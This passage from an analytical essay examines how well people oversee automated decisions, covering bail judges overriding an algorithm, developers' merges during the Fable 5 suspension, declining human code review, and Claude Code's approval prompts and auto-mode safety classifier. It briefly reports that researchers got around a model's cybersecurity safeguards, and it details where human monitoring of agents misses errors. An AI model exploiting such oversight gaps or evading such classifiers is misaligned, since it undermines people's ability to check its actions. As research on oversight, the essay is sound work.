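A second natural experiment in the study uses shocking cases that judges occasionally hear, in which the defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. A different judge usually ordered that release, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendants in the queue.

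Judges nevertheless released defendants at a rate 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts (standard error 1.7), with the rate back to normal by the fourth. The mix of cases had hardly changed. Most of the extra detentions came from judges overriding recommendations to release. The release rate fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and by only 0.7 points for white defendants.

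Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction and report that misconduct among released defendants did not fall. The misconduct estimate, with a standard error of 2.5 points, is too imprecise to support that interpretation much. Even if the additional detainees had been twice as risky as the average released defendant, jailing them would have lowered the misconduct rate by only about one point. The quick return to normal and the concentration on non-white defendants are better evidence of overreaction, since a judge who had learned something useful about risk would have little reason to disregard it within days.

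The drop was 5.6 points among low-skill judges, while high-skill judges showed no drop. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is suggestive at best (p = 0.064).

### Whether judges had other aims

If a judge knowingly accepts a higher risk of a missed hearing so that a defendant can keep a job, the study would count the extra misconduct against the judge, even though the judge made no prediction error. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They accept that judges might have other aims anyway, in which case the judges still fall short of their legal mandate, but not necessarily because they predict badly.

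The researchers also tested several aims that judges might have. When they counted only violent arrests, 94% of judges underperformed the algorithm, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% did. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants of equal risk, which suggests that the others were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Because judges might favour certain kinds of defendant, the researchers repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and type of charge. At least 74% of judges underperformed in every group.

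These checks make it hard to explain the result as a simple preference for one recorded group or one type of misconduct. They can't rule out that judges have aims that depend on facts missing from the data, such as whether a defendant cares for a sick parent.

The algorithm's target may also be too narrow. An arrest isn't proof of a crime, and arrests depend on where police patrol. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* that algorithms answer simple questions and often leave out more important ones, and that deciding whom to jail before trial is a philosophical and political matter. The cost-weighted test answers only part of this objection, because it counts the cost of misconduct but not of detention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an evaluation that would count both. Holding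 the release rate fixed keeps the number of people in jail the same, but jail harms some people more than others. A judge who took this into account could do more good than the algorithm, even with a higher rate of misconduct among the people released.

### Other professions with missing outcomes

Lenders see repayment only from people they lend to, employers see job performance only from people they hire, and doctors see test results only for patients they test. Angelova and colleagues suggest using their method in all three fields, wherever assignment is quasi-random and the decision-maker's aim is known and measurable. Identifying and measuring that aim will often be harder than in a bail court, since an employer, for example, may want someone who is productive, gets on with colleagues and stays for years.

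Selective labels also matter to regulators. Liu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and that figures based only on visible outcomes can misstate that accuracy. They also show that it is sometimes possible to construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for two groups of people, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

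Some professions largely avoid this problem. Experts can re-read a scan whatever the radiologist reported, and a software team can test a code change that a reviewer rejected. A planner who changes a sales forecast will see the actual sales either way, unless stock runs out. Companies can also randomly limit or block overrides to see what would have happened without them. That would be much harder to justify when the override decides whether someone goes to jail.

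## Developers who lost access to one model for 19 days

The bail study compared different judges using the same algorithm, whereas the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 let researchers compare the same people using different models. Hua used public records of Fable 5 users' pull requests to test whether developers get more done with a stronger model. Although the study was about productivity, its data also show how little one can infer from a merge about how the code was checked.

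### The suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models kept running. Four members of Congress, who understood the order to be a worldwide licence requirement, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lutnick announced on 30 June that the department had withdrawn the controls (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored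 access on 1 July.

The government issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, a reason unrelated to how often developers merged their code. Developers also had little chance to prepare, because the order came without warning in a secret letter, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

Fable 5 came back slightly different. Anthropic had added a safety filter that blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, most subscribers could also spend at most half their weekly usage on Fable 5.

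### The effect on merges

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add a line to a pull request that names the model it used. Hua found 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the model's first three days, and compared them with the 8,908 developers who stayed on Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available during the suspension.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Share of the 297 developers' Claude pull requests that named it |
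|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | – |
| 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% |
| 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July | Available again | 26.9% |

The table omits the weekend after the cut-off and the day of the restoration, because pull requests from those days could contain code that the previous model had written. With a separate term for each period, the difference-in-differences regression becomes:

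Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀·P0ᵢₜ + β₁·P1ᵢₜ + β₃·P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is 1 if a pull request that developer *i* opened on day *t* merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. αᵢ and γₜ are defined as before. P0, P1 and P3 equal 1 for the affected developers' pull requests before the release, during the first three days and after the restoration, respectively. The suspension has no term, so each β compares one period with the suspension, after allowing for the change in the comparison group. Hua's main estimate is the average of the coefficients for the two periods with access, (β₁ + β₃)/2.

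Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for everything. Dividing this estimate by the 54-point difference in use gives an effect of +2.7 points for pull requests that used it (−2.6 to +8.0).

The earlier placebo result (the coefficient β₀) was −2.6 points, nearly twice the size of the estimated effect, so a modest drift between the groups could have hidden a real benefit or produced a false one. A version of the analysis that allowed for a steady weekly trend gave almost the same result as the main one (+1.6).

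The main estimate also counts every pull request equally, which gives the most prolific developers the most influence. When Hua included all the developers' pull requests and counted each developer equally, the estimate was +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). This was the only statistically significant result among many variants, so it may be due to chance. But a typical developer could have gained a few points more than the main estimate.

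### Five upgrades that developers chose

Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades, comparing each developer's pull requests in the week before a release with those in the week after. The benchmark in the table, SWE-Bench Pro, tests models on coding tasks from real software projects.

| Upgrade in 2026 | Benchmark gain (points) | Developers who switched | Change in share merged within seven days (points) |
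|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7, April | 10.9 | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8, May | 4.9 | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5, July | 10.0 | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5, September | 10.7 | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5, September | 18.1 | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

The pooled change was −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). This interval is much narrower than the one for the suspension, but the evidence is weaker because these developers chose whether and when to switch. Someone may adopt a new model when starting a new project, for example. The share of pull requests that developers opened in their own repositories rose from 64% to 75% after they switched, so their work did change somewhat.

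Developers who stayed on another model could in principle serve as a comparison group. Subtracting their change gives −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9), but for two of the five upgrades this group had only 27 developers.

### Why a merge is not a review

Developers merged 95% of the pull requests in Hua's sample themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. Some of the merges may have been automatic, since a script can merge code through the author's account.

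Any checking probably took place before the developer opened the pull request. When the agent produces something wrong, the developer can tell it to try again, and the rejected attempt never becomes a pull request. Other developers edit the code afterwards. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding by Watanabe and colleagues that most pull requests from Claude Code were merged, but nearly half of those only after human revision. Counting only unmerged pull requests as overrides would miss both the rejected attempts and the revisions.

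A recorded review doesn't show that a person checked the code, because the reviewer may also be an AI. In repositories that had pull requests from both people and agents, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found reviews on 71% of the agents' pull requests. Of these reviews, 58% involved only AI agents and 8% involved only people. Companies often require a second person's approval, though human review fell at the company that He and colleagues studied.

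The merge rate also had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, 84% of developers had all their pull requests merged, and 94.5% of pull requests merged within seven days, so even a perfect model could have added only 5.5 points. Hua therefore looked at merges within one hour, which started at around 75%, and found no change either (0.0 points with access to Fable 5, −5.8 to +5.8). Better models might have a more visible effect in popular projects with stricter maintainers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 61% of closed pull requests by AI agents had merged in repositories with at least 500 stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub.

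If few pull requests fail to merge, people can't be catching many errors at that stage. The override rate includes *e·c*, the errors that people catch, so *c* cannot exceed the override rate divided by *e*. If 6% of pull requests fail to merge and 20% contain a serious error, people stop at most 30% of the faulty ones when they make the final decision to merge.

GitHub's automated checks give some idea of how often developers merge code with problems. In the upgrade data, 85% of pull requests ran such checks and 19% of those had at least one failure, which is about 16% of all pull requests. Only about 6% of all pull requests failed to merge within a week, so developers must have merged at least a tenth with a failed check on record. Some of these failures were probably trivial, and developers may have fixed others before merging.

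Hua looked for the model's name in pull request descriptions, so few pull requests qualify for the study. Among 1,219 merged pull requests whose code history named a Claude model, only 1.0% also named it in the description. During the suspension, the affected developers labelled 6.7% of their pull requests as Claude's, down from 16.5% in the first three days of Fable 5. If they moved their easier or harder tasks to other companies' models, the labelled pull requests from the two periods are not quite comparable. Including all their pull requests, labelled or not, gives an effect of +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But few of these named Fable 5 even when it was available, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

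### When a version switch reveals the catch rate

A switch between models can reveal the catch rate if the log records real overrides and the error rate of each version is known. Suppose the old version is wrong in 10% of cases and the new one in 5%, and the override rate falls from 12% to 9%. If people check equally well throughout, then:

0.12 = 0.10·*c* + 0.90·*f*

0.09 = 0.05·*c* + 0.95·*f*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.03 = 0.05·(*c* − *f*), so *c* − *f* is 0.60. The first equation can also be written as 0.12 = *f* + 0.10·(*c* − *f*), which makes *f* 6% and *c* 66%. In general, with *r₁* and *r₂* as the two override rates:

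*r₁* − *r₂* = (*e₁* − *e₂*)·(*c* − *f*)

An unchanged override rate can therefore mean that the two versions make the same number of errors, or that people can't tell right outputs from wrong ones (*c* = *f*). Hua's result fits both explanations, but Hua favours the first and suggests that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do.

Benchmark scores are not a reliable substitute for the missing error rates, because benchmark tasks differ from the tasks that developers gave these models. Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, and each pull request that used it was 2.7 points more likely to merge. Using the benchmark gap as the difference in error rates would put *c* − *f* at only 0.25, but the interval around the 2.7 points would allow anything from below zero to 0.74.

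The calculation can be badly wrong if reviewers' checking changes along with the model. Suppose reviewers relax after getting the better version, and their catch rate drops from 66% to 50%. The new override rate is then 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.06, or 8.2%. The same calculation now gives *c* − *f* = 0.038/0.05 = 0.76, *f* = 4.4% and *c* = 80%, which is higher than the true catch rate either before or after the change.

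| What happens after the switch | New override rate | Catch rate from the calculation | True catch rate after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking stays the same | 9.0% | 66% | 66% |
| *c* falls to 50% | 8.2% | 80% | 50% |
| *c* rises to 80% | 9.7% | 53% | 80% |
| *f* falls from 6% to 4% | 7.1% | 100% | 66% |
| *c* falls to 60% and *f* to 5% | 7.75% | 89% | 60% |

Small changes matter so much because, at these error rates, *c* = 19·*r₁* − 18·*r₂*. A change of one percentage point in either override rate moves the estimated catch rate by 18 or 19 points, and chance alone can easily cause such a change. With 1,000 independent decisions on each version, the 95% interval around the 66% estimate would extend about 50 points either way. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 100,000 decisions on each. The error rates have to be accurate too. If the new version were wrong in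 6% of cases rather than 5%, the true catch rate would be 80% instead of 66%.

The assumption that checking stays constant is doubtful, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it becomes rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, a version with fewer errors would lower both *c* and *f*, as in the last row of the table, and the calculation would overstate the catch rate.

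Vigilance may also depend on how recently something visibly went wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 such faults when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the fault. The numbers are small, and catch rates before and after a visible failure were almost identical overall (39% and 40%), so this is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

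The same experiment provides stronger evidence of a different problem, that some errors are much harder to catch than others. Participants resolved between 8% and 75% of the faults, depending on the task. A new model may eliminate the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, in which case *c* falls even though people check exactly as before.

A comparison group that keeps the old version would reveal a general drift in checking, but not a change caused by the new version. Switching back to the old version helps detect that change. If the old version's error rate is still 10% but the override rate doesn't return to 12%, checking has changed. The suspension had this on-and-off pattern, although most developers' pull requests no longer named Fable 5 after its return. As with the clot detector, having experts grade a sample of both accepted and rejected outputs would be better still, and would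 make the equations unnecessary.

### Changes that users don't know about

Developers knew immediately that Fable 5 was gone. They may have checked the replacement's work more carefully because they considered the model weaker, or less carefully because they already knew it well. When a switch is announced, it is hard to separate people's response to the new output from their response to the announcement. An unannounced drop in quality is a better test of vigilance because people at first have only the output to go on.

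Claude Code went through several such changes in spring 2026, which Anthropic describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium | A message in the product |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | None |
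| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep answers short reduced coding quality | Apparently none |

The April instruction is a poor test because Anthropic introduced it on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Anyone who upgraded that week got both, which may partly explain why that upgrade has the most negative estimate in Hua's study. The loss of quality was also small, with a 3% drop on one of Anthropic's evaluations. If that meant three more errors per 100 outputs, reviewers who catch 66% of errors and wrongly override 6% of correct outputs would override only 1.8 percentage points more often. Detecting that rise reliably would take roughly 4,300 decisions in each period.

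The bug that deleted reasoning is a more promising natural experiment because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. Researchers with access to Anthropic's logs could compare the change in rejection rate in those sessions with the change in other sessions by the same users. Idle sessions probably involve different kinds of work from the others, but comparing changes cancels out that difference if it was the same before and during the bug. Anthropic could also run the faulty version again on test tasks to measure how many errors the bug added, which nobody could do for the broken risk scores in Allegheny County.

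Many users noticed that something was wrong. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Anthropic explained what had happened about seven weeks after the first change, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). The complaints don't provide a catch rate, because nobody knows how many users accepted the worse code without noticing. Anthropic's own engineers also missed the bug, which passed several human and automated code reviews.

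Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). User interruptions rose from 0.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 of the agent's actions, according to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026). An interruption is a kind of override, so the team seems to have noticed a drop in quality and stepped in more often. However, the data come from one group of engineers with demanding work, and Laurenzo dates the decline to February, before any of the three changes. A team that already suspects the tool is getting worse will also interrupt it more, so a drop in quality is no longer a clean test once rumours about it spread.

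Laurenzo also reported that the model was reasoning less. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied, in a comment reproduced on Brian Lovin's website, that an update had stopped saving the model's reasoning in users' local transcripts and that this had probably influenced the analysis. The change wouldn't affect the count of interruptions, but it could make the model seem to reason less than it did.

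An earlier fault might allow an even better test. Between 5 August and 4 September 2025, a bug reduced the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, according to a status notice that Willison (2025) quotes. One problem that summer was that some requests went to the wrong servers (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). If the misrouting was unrelated to the task, a developer could have received normal and degraded answers to similar requests on the same day without knowing which was which. Comparing how often developers rejected each kind would come close to a randomised experiment, but it would require Anthropic's routing records and a log of what the developers did with each answer.

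## Code review at a company where AI came to write most changes

Most developers in Hua's sample merged their own changes, which left little review to study. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, coworkers originally reviewed 89% of pull requests. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, and the share of pull requests with any human review had fallen to 68%.

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Developers first used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and later mostly Claude Code. In their study, He and colleagues combined the usage logs of both tools with the records of 196,212 pull requests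 from January 2024 to April 2026. They identified AI-written changes by the company's own label, but could not see how the company assigns it.

The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The number of active developers also grew, so the company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, leaving each with about twice as many pull requests.

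### How the company absorbed the extra changes

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares hide the growth in volume. Suppose the company had 100 pull requests at first and 310 at the end. Reviewers would have commented on 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310. The number that nobody reviewed would have risen from 11 to 99. So people commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many went through without any human review. (This is rough, because the shares and the volume may not start from the same months.)

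The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. People may be able to fit in only a fairly fixed amount of detailed review alongside their own work.

Many pull requests that no human reviewed did get an automated review. At the end of the period, 32% of all pull requests had no human review and 16% had no automated review, so between 16% and 32% had only an automated review. Because about 10% of changes lacked the AI label, at least 22% of all pull requests were AI-written and had no human review on record.

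Part of the fall in human review was company policy. Late in the period, management decided that some pull requests didn't need human review and began sending them through AI review and automatic approval, so automation bias alone doesn't explain the fall.

Skipping review also made the company faster overall. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours or so from first commit to merge, and that threshold then fell. For pull requests with a commented human review, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Detailed review had not become any quicker, but fewer changes went through it.

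### What a silent approval can mean

He and colleagues call an approval without a written comment a silent approval. This is convenient to measure because code-hosting platforms record it automatically. Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share with a comment fell from 44% (39/89) to 31% (21/68), which looks as if reviewers became less careful.

An approval without comments may mean the reviewer didn't look carefully, but careful reviewers also approve without comment when they find nothing wrong. AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, so it may already have pointed out the small mistakes that people used to comment on. If the code improved, equally careful reviewers would also have less to comment on.

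A comment doesn't prove that the reviewer caught an error, either. It may be a question or a remark about style, and the author may ignore it. So neither measure shows what share of errors reviewers catch.

The average number of human comments per pull request was higher after June 2025, although a smaller share of pull requests had a reviewer's comment. Discussion may have concentrated on fewer, larger changes, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Some of the increase could also be replies to AI reviewers, if the count includes authors' own comments.

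An approval without comment is unremarkable for a five-line change but suspicious for a 500-line change opened a minute earlier. Researchers could tell these cases apart because the company's records include the size of each change and the time of each review.

### Which results have a comparison group

| Result | What the researchers compared | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developers opened more pull requests after they started using AI | The same developers before and after, relative to colleagues | Developers chose when to start |
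| AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer from first human review to closing | Labelled and unlabelled changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size | The label may go to harder tasks |
| Human review fell from 89% to 68% | The whole company, earlier and later | Anything else that changed, including the approval policy |

Only the first result can support a causal claim, and only if the parallel trends assumption holds. He and colleagues present the review trends as descriptive, because a single company followed over time has no control group.

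The different adoption dates can't easily solve this problem, because developers who don't use AI still review the work of colleagues who do, so their load rises too. In a study that tracked reviewers before and after each began using AI, He and colleagues found that silent approvals grew faster than commented reviews. But the date a reviewer began using AI is when their own coding changed, which may have little to do with when AI-written changes began to fill their queue.

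Comparing repositories, the separate projects that hold the company's code, might work better. AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. If human review fell mainly in the newer repositories, workload would be a likely cause. A similar fall in both would suggest a general policy or a change of habits. He and colleagues did not split the review figures by repository age.

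AI-labelled changes were as likely to get a human review as the same author's other changes in the same month, and they drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers do not seem to have given AI's work less attention, but by the end there were few unlabelled changes left to compare.

### How early adopters distort the output estimates

Staggered adoption can badly distort the ordinary difference-in-differences regression if the effect of AI grows with use.

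Suppose two developers each open 20 pull requests a month without AI. One starts using AI in month 2 and the other in month 3. For each developer, AI adds two pull requests in the first month and eight in the second.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Late adopter | 20 | 20 | 22 |

The true effects are +2 and +8 for the early adopter and +2 for the late one, which average +4. In month 2, the late adopter is a fair comparison, and the estimate is (22 − 20) − (20 − 20) = +2. In month 3, the regression also uses the early adopter as a comparison for the late one. That gives (22 − 20) − (28 − 22) = −4, because the growth in the early adopter's gain is subtracted as if it were a general trend. Averaging the two estimates gives −1, although AI raised output in every month of use.

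*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution by the economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess. Their method uses observations without AI to estimate each person's usual level and each month's general change. It then predicts what adopters would have done without AI and subtracts the prediction from what they did. If a third developer never adopts and stays at 20, the method predicts 20 for everyone and recovers the true effects. Another method, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, compares adopters only with people who have not yet adopted.

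At the company, the estimated effect of adoption on monthly pull requests depends heavily on the method. The estimates are in logarithms, so an estimate of *b* means an increase of 100·(*eᵇ* − 1) percent.

| Method | Estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with one company-wide step in June 2025 | +0.354 | 42% |
| Regression with a separate term for each month | +0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +0.162 (not significant) | 18% |
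| Borusyak and colleagues | +0.132 (p < 0.10) | 14% |

Most of this fall comes from adding the monthly terms. The first regression allows for only one company-wide change, in June 2025, so its estimate of AI's effect may include other increases before or after that date. Bad comparisons with early adopters are unlikely to explain the fall. When an effect grows over time, these comparisons normally push the estimate down, as in the example, so removing them should raise it.

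He and colleagues think that the last two methods understate the effect. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, including among developers who had not adopted AI according to the usage logs. Both methods treat that rise as if it would have happened without AI. But 36 of the 113 developers classed as non-users had opened at least one AI-labelled pull request, so AI probably caused some of the rise in the comparison group too. They also argue that a single average poorly summarizes an effect that grows. Their preferred estimate, which allows for growth, is that developers at April 2026 levels of use opened 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI.

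Hidden AI use is a good reason to expect an underestimate. The rest of the argument depends on AI having caused the company-wide rise, but automatic approval and pressure to meet the target may have contributed. Counting the 36 developers as adopters raised the first estimate from +0.354 to +0.410. Applying the same correction to the two more cautious methods would be a better test, but He and colleagues report it only for the first method. For now, 14–22% seems the safer range for the average gain. The doubled load per reviewer is a simple count that doesn't depend on the method, but the estimate of how much AI contributed to it does.

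### What reverts miss

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly, and it did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. Reverts should have become more common if thinner review had let much more bad code through. He and colleagues therefore see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower or less visible damage.

Reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead, which an AI agent lets them do with little effort. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The data don't distinguish fixes for old faults from fixes for new ones. AI tools write more regular pull request titles, which may have made fixes easier to identify.

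Security weaknesses and code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for months. The number of reverts also depends partly on oversight, because developers who read less of the code may find fewer of its faults.

He and colleagues also measured whether the same developer opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of a merge. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to do so after AI-labelled changes, but they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, which served as a placebo test. The two increases differed by 0.3 points (p = 0.78), so developers with AI-labelled changes were apparently just busier. The test is weak because a fix followed 45.5% of all merges within a week, often presumably for unrelated reasons, and because it misses repairs by anyone else.

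The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%. He et al. describe this as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more changes, which would suggest stronger oversight. Authors may also have abandoned more of their agents' attempts, or some recent pull requests may still have been open when the data ended.

### Quality and review in other studies

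The Cursor study by He, Miller and colleagues measured some of the problems that don't lead to reverts. It compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not, using the method of Borusyak and colleagues. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and a measure of code complexity rose by 42%. Both increases lasted, while the gain in speed disappeared after two months. Much of these increases came from having more code. In a separate analysis that allowed for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher.

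The study did not measure review, and half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many had few people to check each other's work. Its results may not carry over to a company with hundreds of engineers and newer tools, but they show that code can become harder to understand without causing an immediate failure that would prompt a revert.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Agents that work alongside the developer increased pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. The researchers infer that human bottlenecks, such as review, caused the gap, but they did not observe how people reviewed the code. Slow testing or low-value changes could produce the same gap. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review did not hold back merges for long, because more changes bypassed it.

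Demirer and colleagues took their comparison developers from one year earlier to exclude people whose AI use was unrecorded. This avoids the problem of the 36 supposed non-users, but any other change between the two years can affect the estimate. Their only evidence on quality is how many people downloaded or rated new apps.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimated in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that early adopters at Microsoft merged 24% more pull requests over about four months. The researchers did not measure review or quality, and they say the pressing open question is whether the extra output makes better software.

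### A randomised test of reviewers' time

Meta has a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and drafts a patch, a code change meant to resolve it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of the tool in late 2024, both comparing reviews that had AI patches with reviews that had none.

| | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
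|---|---|---|
| Time the change spent in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent viewing it | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |

Reviewers told the researchers they felt they had to check the patches before approving a change. In the second trial, only the author saw a patch by default, though reviewers could still open it. The slowdown was no longer statistically significant, but the p-value of 0.66 implies a 95% interval of roughly −4% to +7% for viewing time, so a slowdown as large as the one in the first trial is not quite ruled out.

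Because Meta assigned the patches at random, this result is much stronger evidence that AI output can add to reviewers' work than the company-wide trends are. Maddila and colleagues treated the extra review time as a harmful side effect and changed the design to remove it, but that time may have been useful for oversight. Code authors applied a similar share of the patches in both trials (10.7% and 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change), so the reviewers' checking made little difference to how many patches were applied, though it could have changed which ones were. To find out, Meta would have to compare how many of the applied patches were faulty in each trial.

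## Approval prompts in a coding agent

Code review starts only after a coding agent has done its work, when it may already have deleted files or sent data outside the company. Claude Code therefore also lets users check individual actions as they come up. In February and August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people do this. It also ran a test in which each participant faced one planted dangerous command, and then stopped asking many users for approval by default.

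### How users can step in

In Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before most file edits, shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) and network use, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user accepts or rejects each request at a permission prompt. In plan mode, the agent studies the task and proposes a plan, which the user can approve or ask the agent to change. The agent normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan.

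Users can also approve certain kinds of command, or all actions, in advance. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place. It blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Approval prompts resume after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In every mode, the user can interrupt the agent while it is working.

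Rejecting an approval prompt or a plan is an override in the ordinary sense. Interruptions are harder to interpret, because a log records when a user stepped in but not whether anyone was watching the rest of the time.

### What changed with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, which the researchers analysed with a tool that kept them from reading the conversations. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.)

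Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and actively monitor the agent instead. Based partly on these figures, it also advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action. Both trends could have several other causes.

One is that casual users may drop out. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Few casual users would do that. Suppose two-thirds of new users are casual, and they approve everything in 10% of sessions and interrupt 3% of turns. The other third are keen users, who approve everything in 40% of sessions and interrupt 9% of turns. If both kinds are equally active at first, the averages for new users are 20% and 5%. Once the casual users have left, the averages are 40% and 9%, although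 nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic can link a user's sessions in Claude Code, so it could remove this problem by following the same people from their tenth session onwards.

The work also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Prompts from people who knew little about the task led to about five agent actions, and those from experts led to about twelve. Longer turns give users more chances to interrupt. If users had a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they would interrupt 4.9% of five-action turns and 8.6% of nine-action turns. That difference would account for nearly the whole rise in interruptions per turn, even if vigilance stayed the same. The expertise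 ratings measured knowledge of the task rather than time spent with the tool, so turns may have lengthened less than this among experienced users. Interruptions per action would be a better measure than interruptions per turn.

Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the growth in automatic approval may just be users discovering how to turn prompts off. Once they do, they can no longer reject an action at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. More interruptions could therefore mean that objections once logged as rejections are now logged as interruptions. Adding rejections and interruptions together would show whether people object more often overall.

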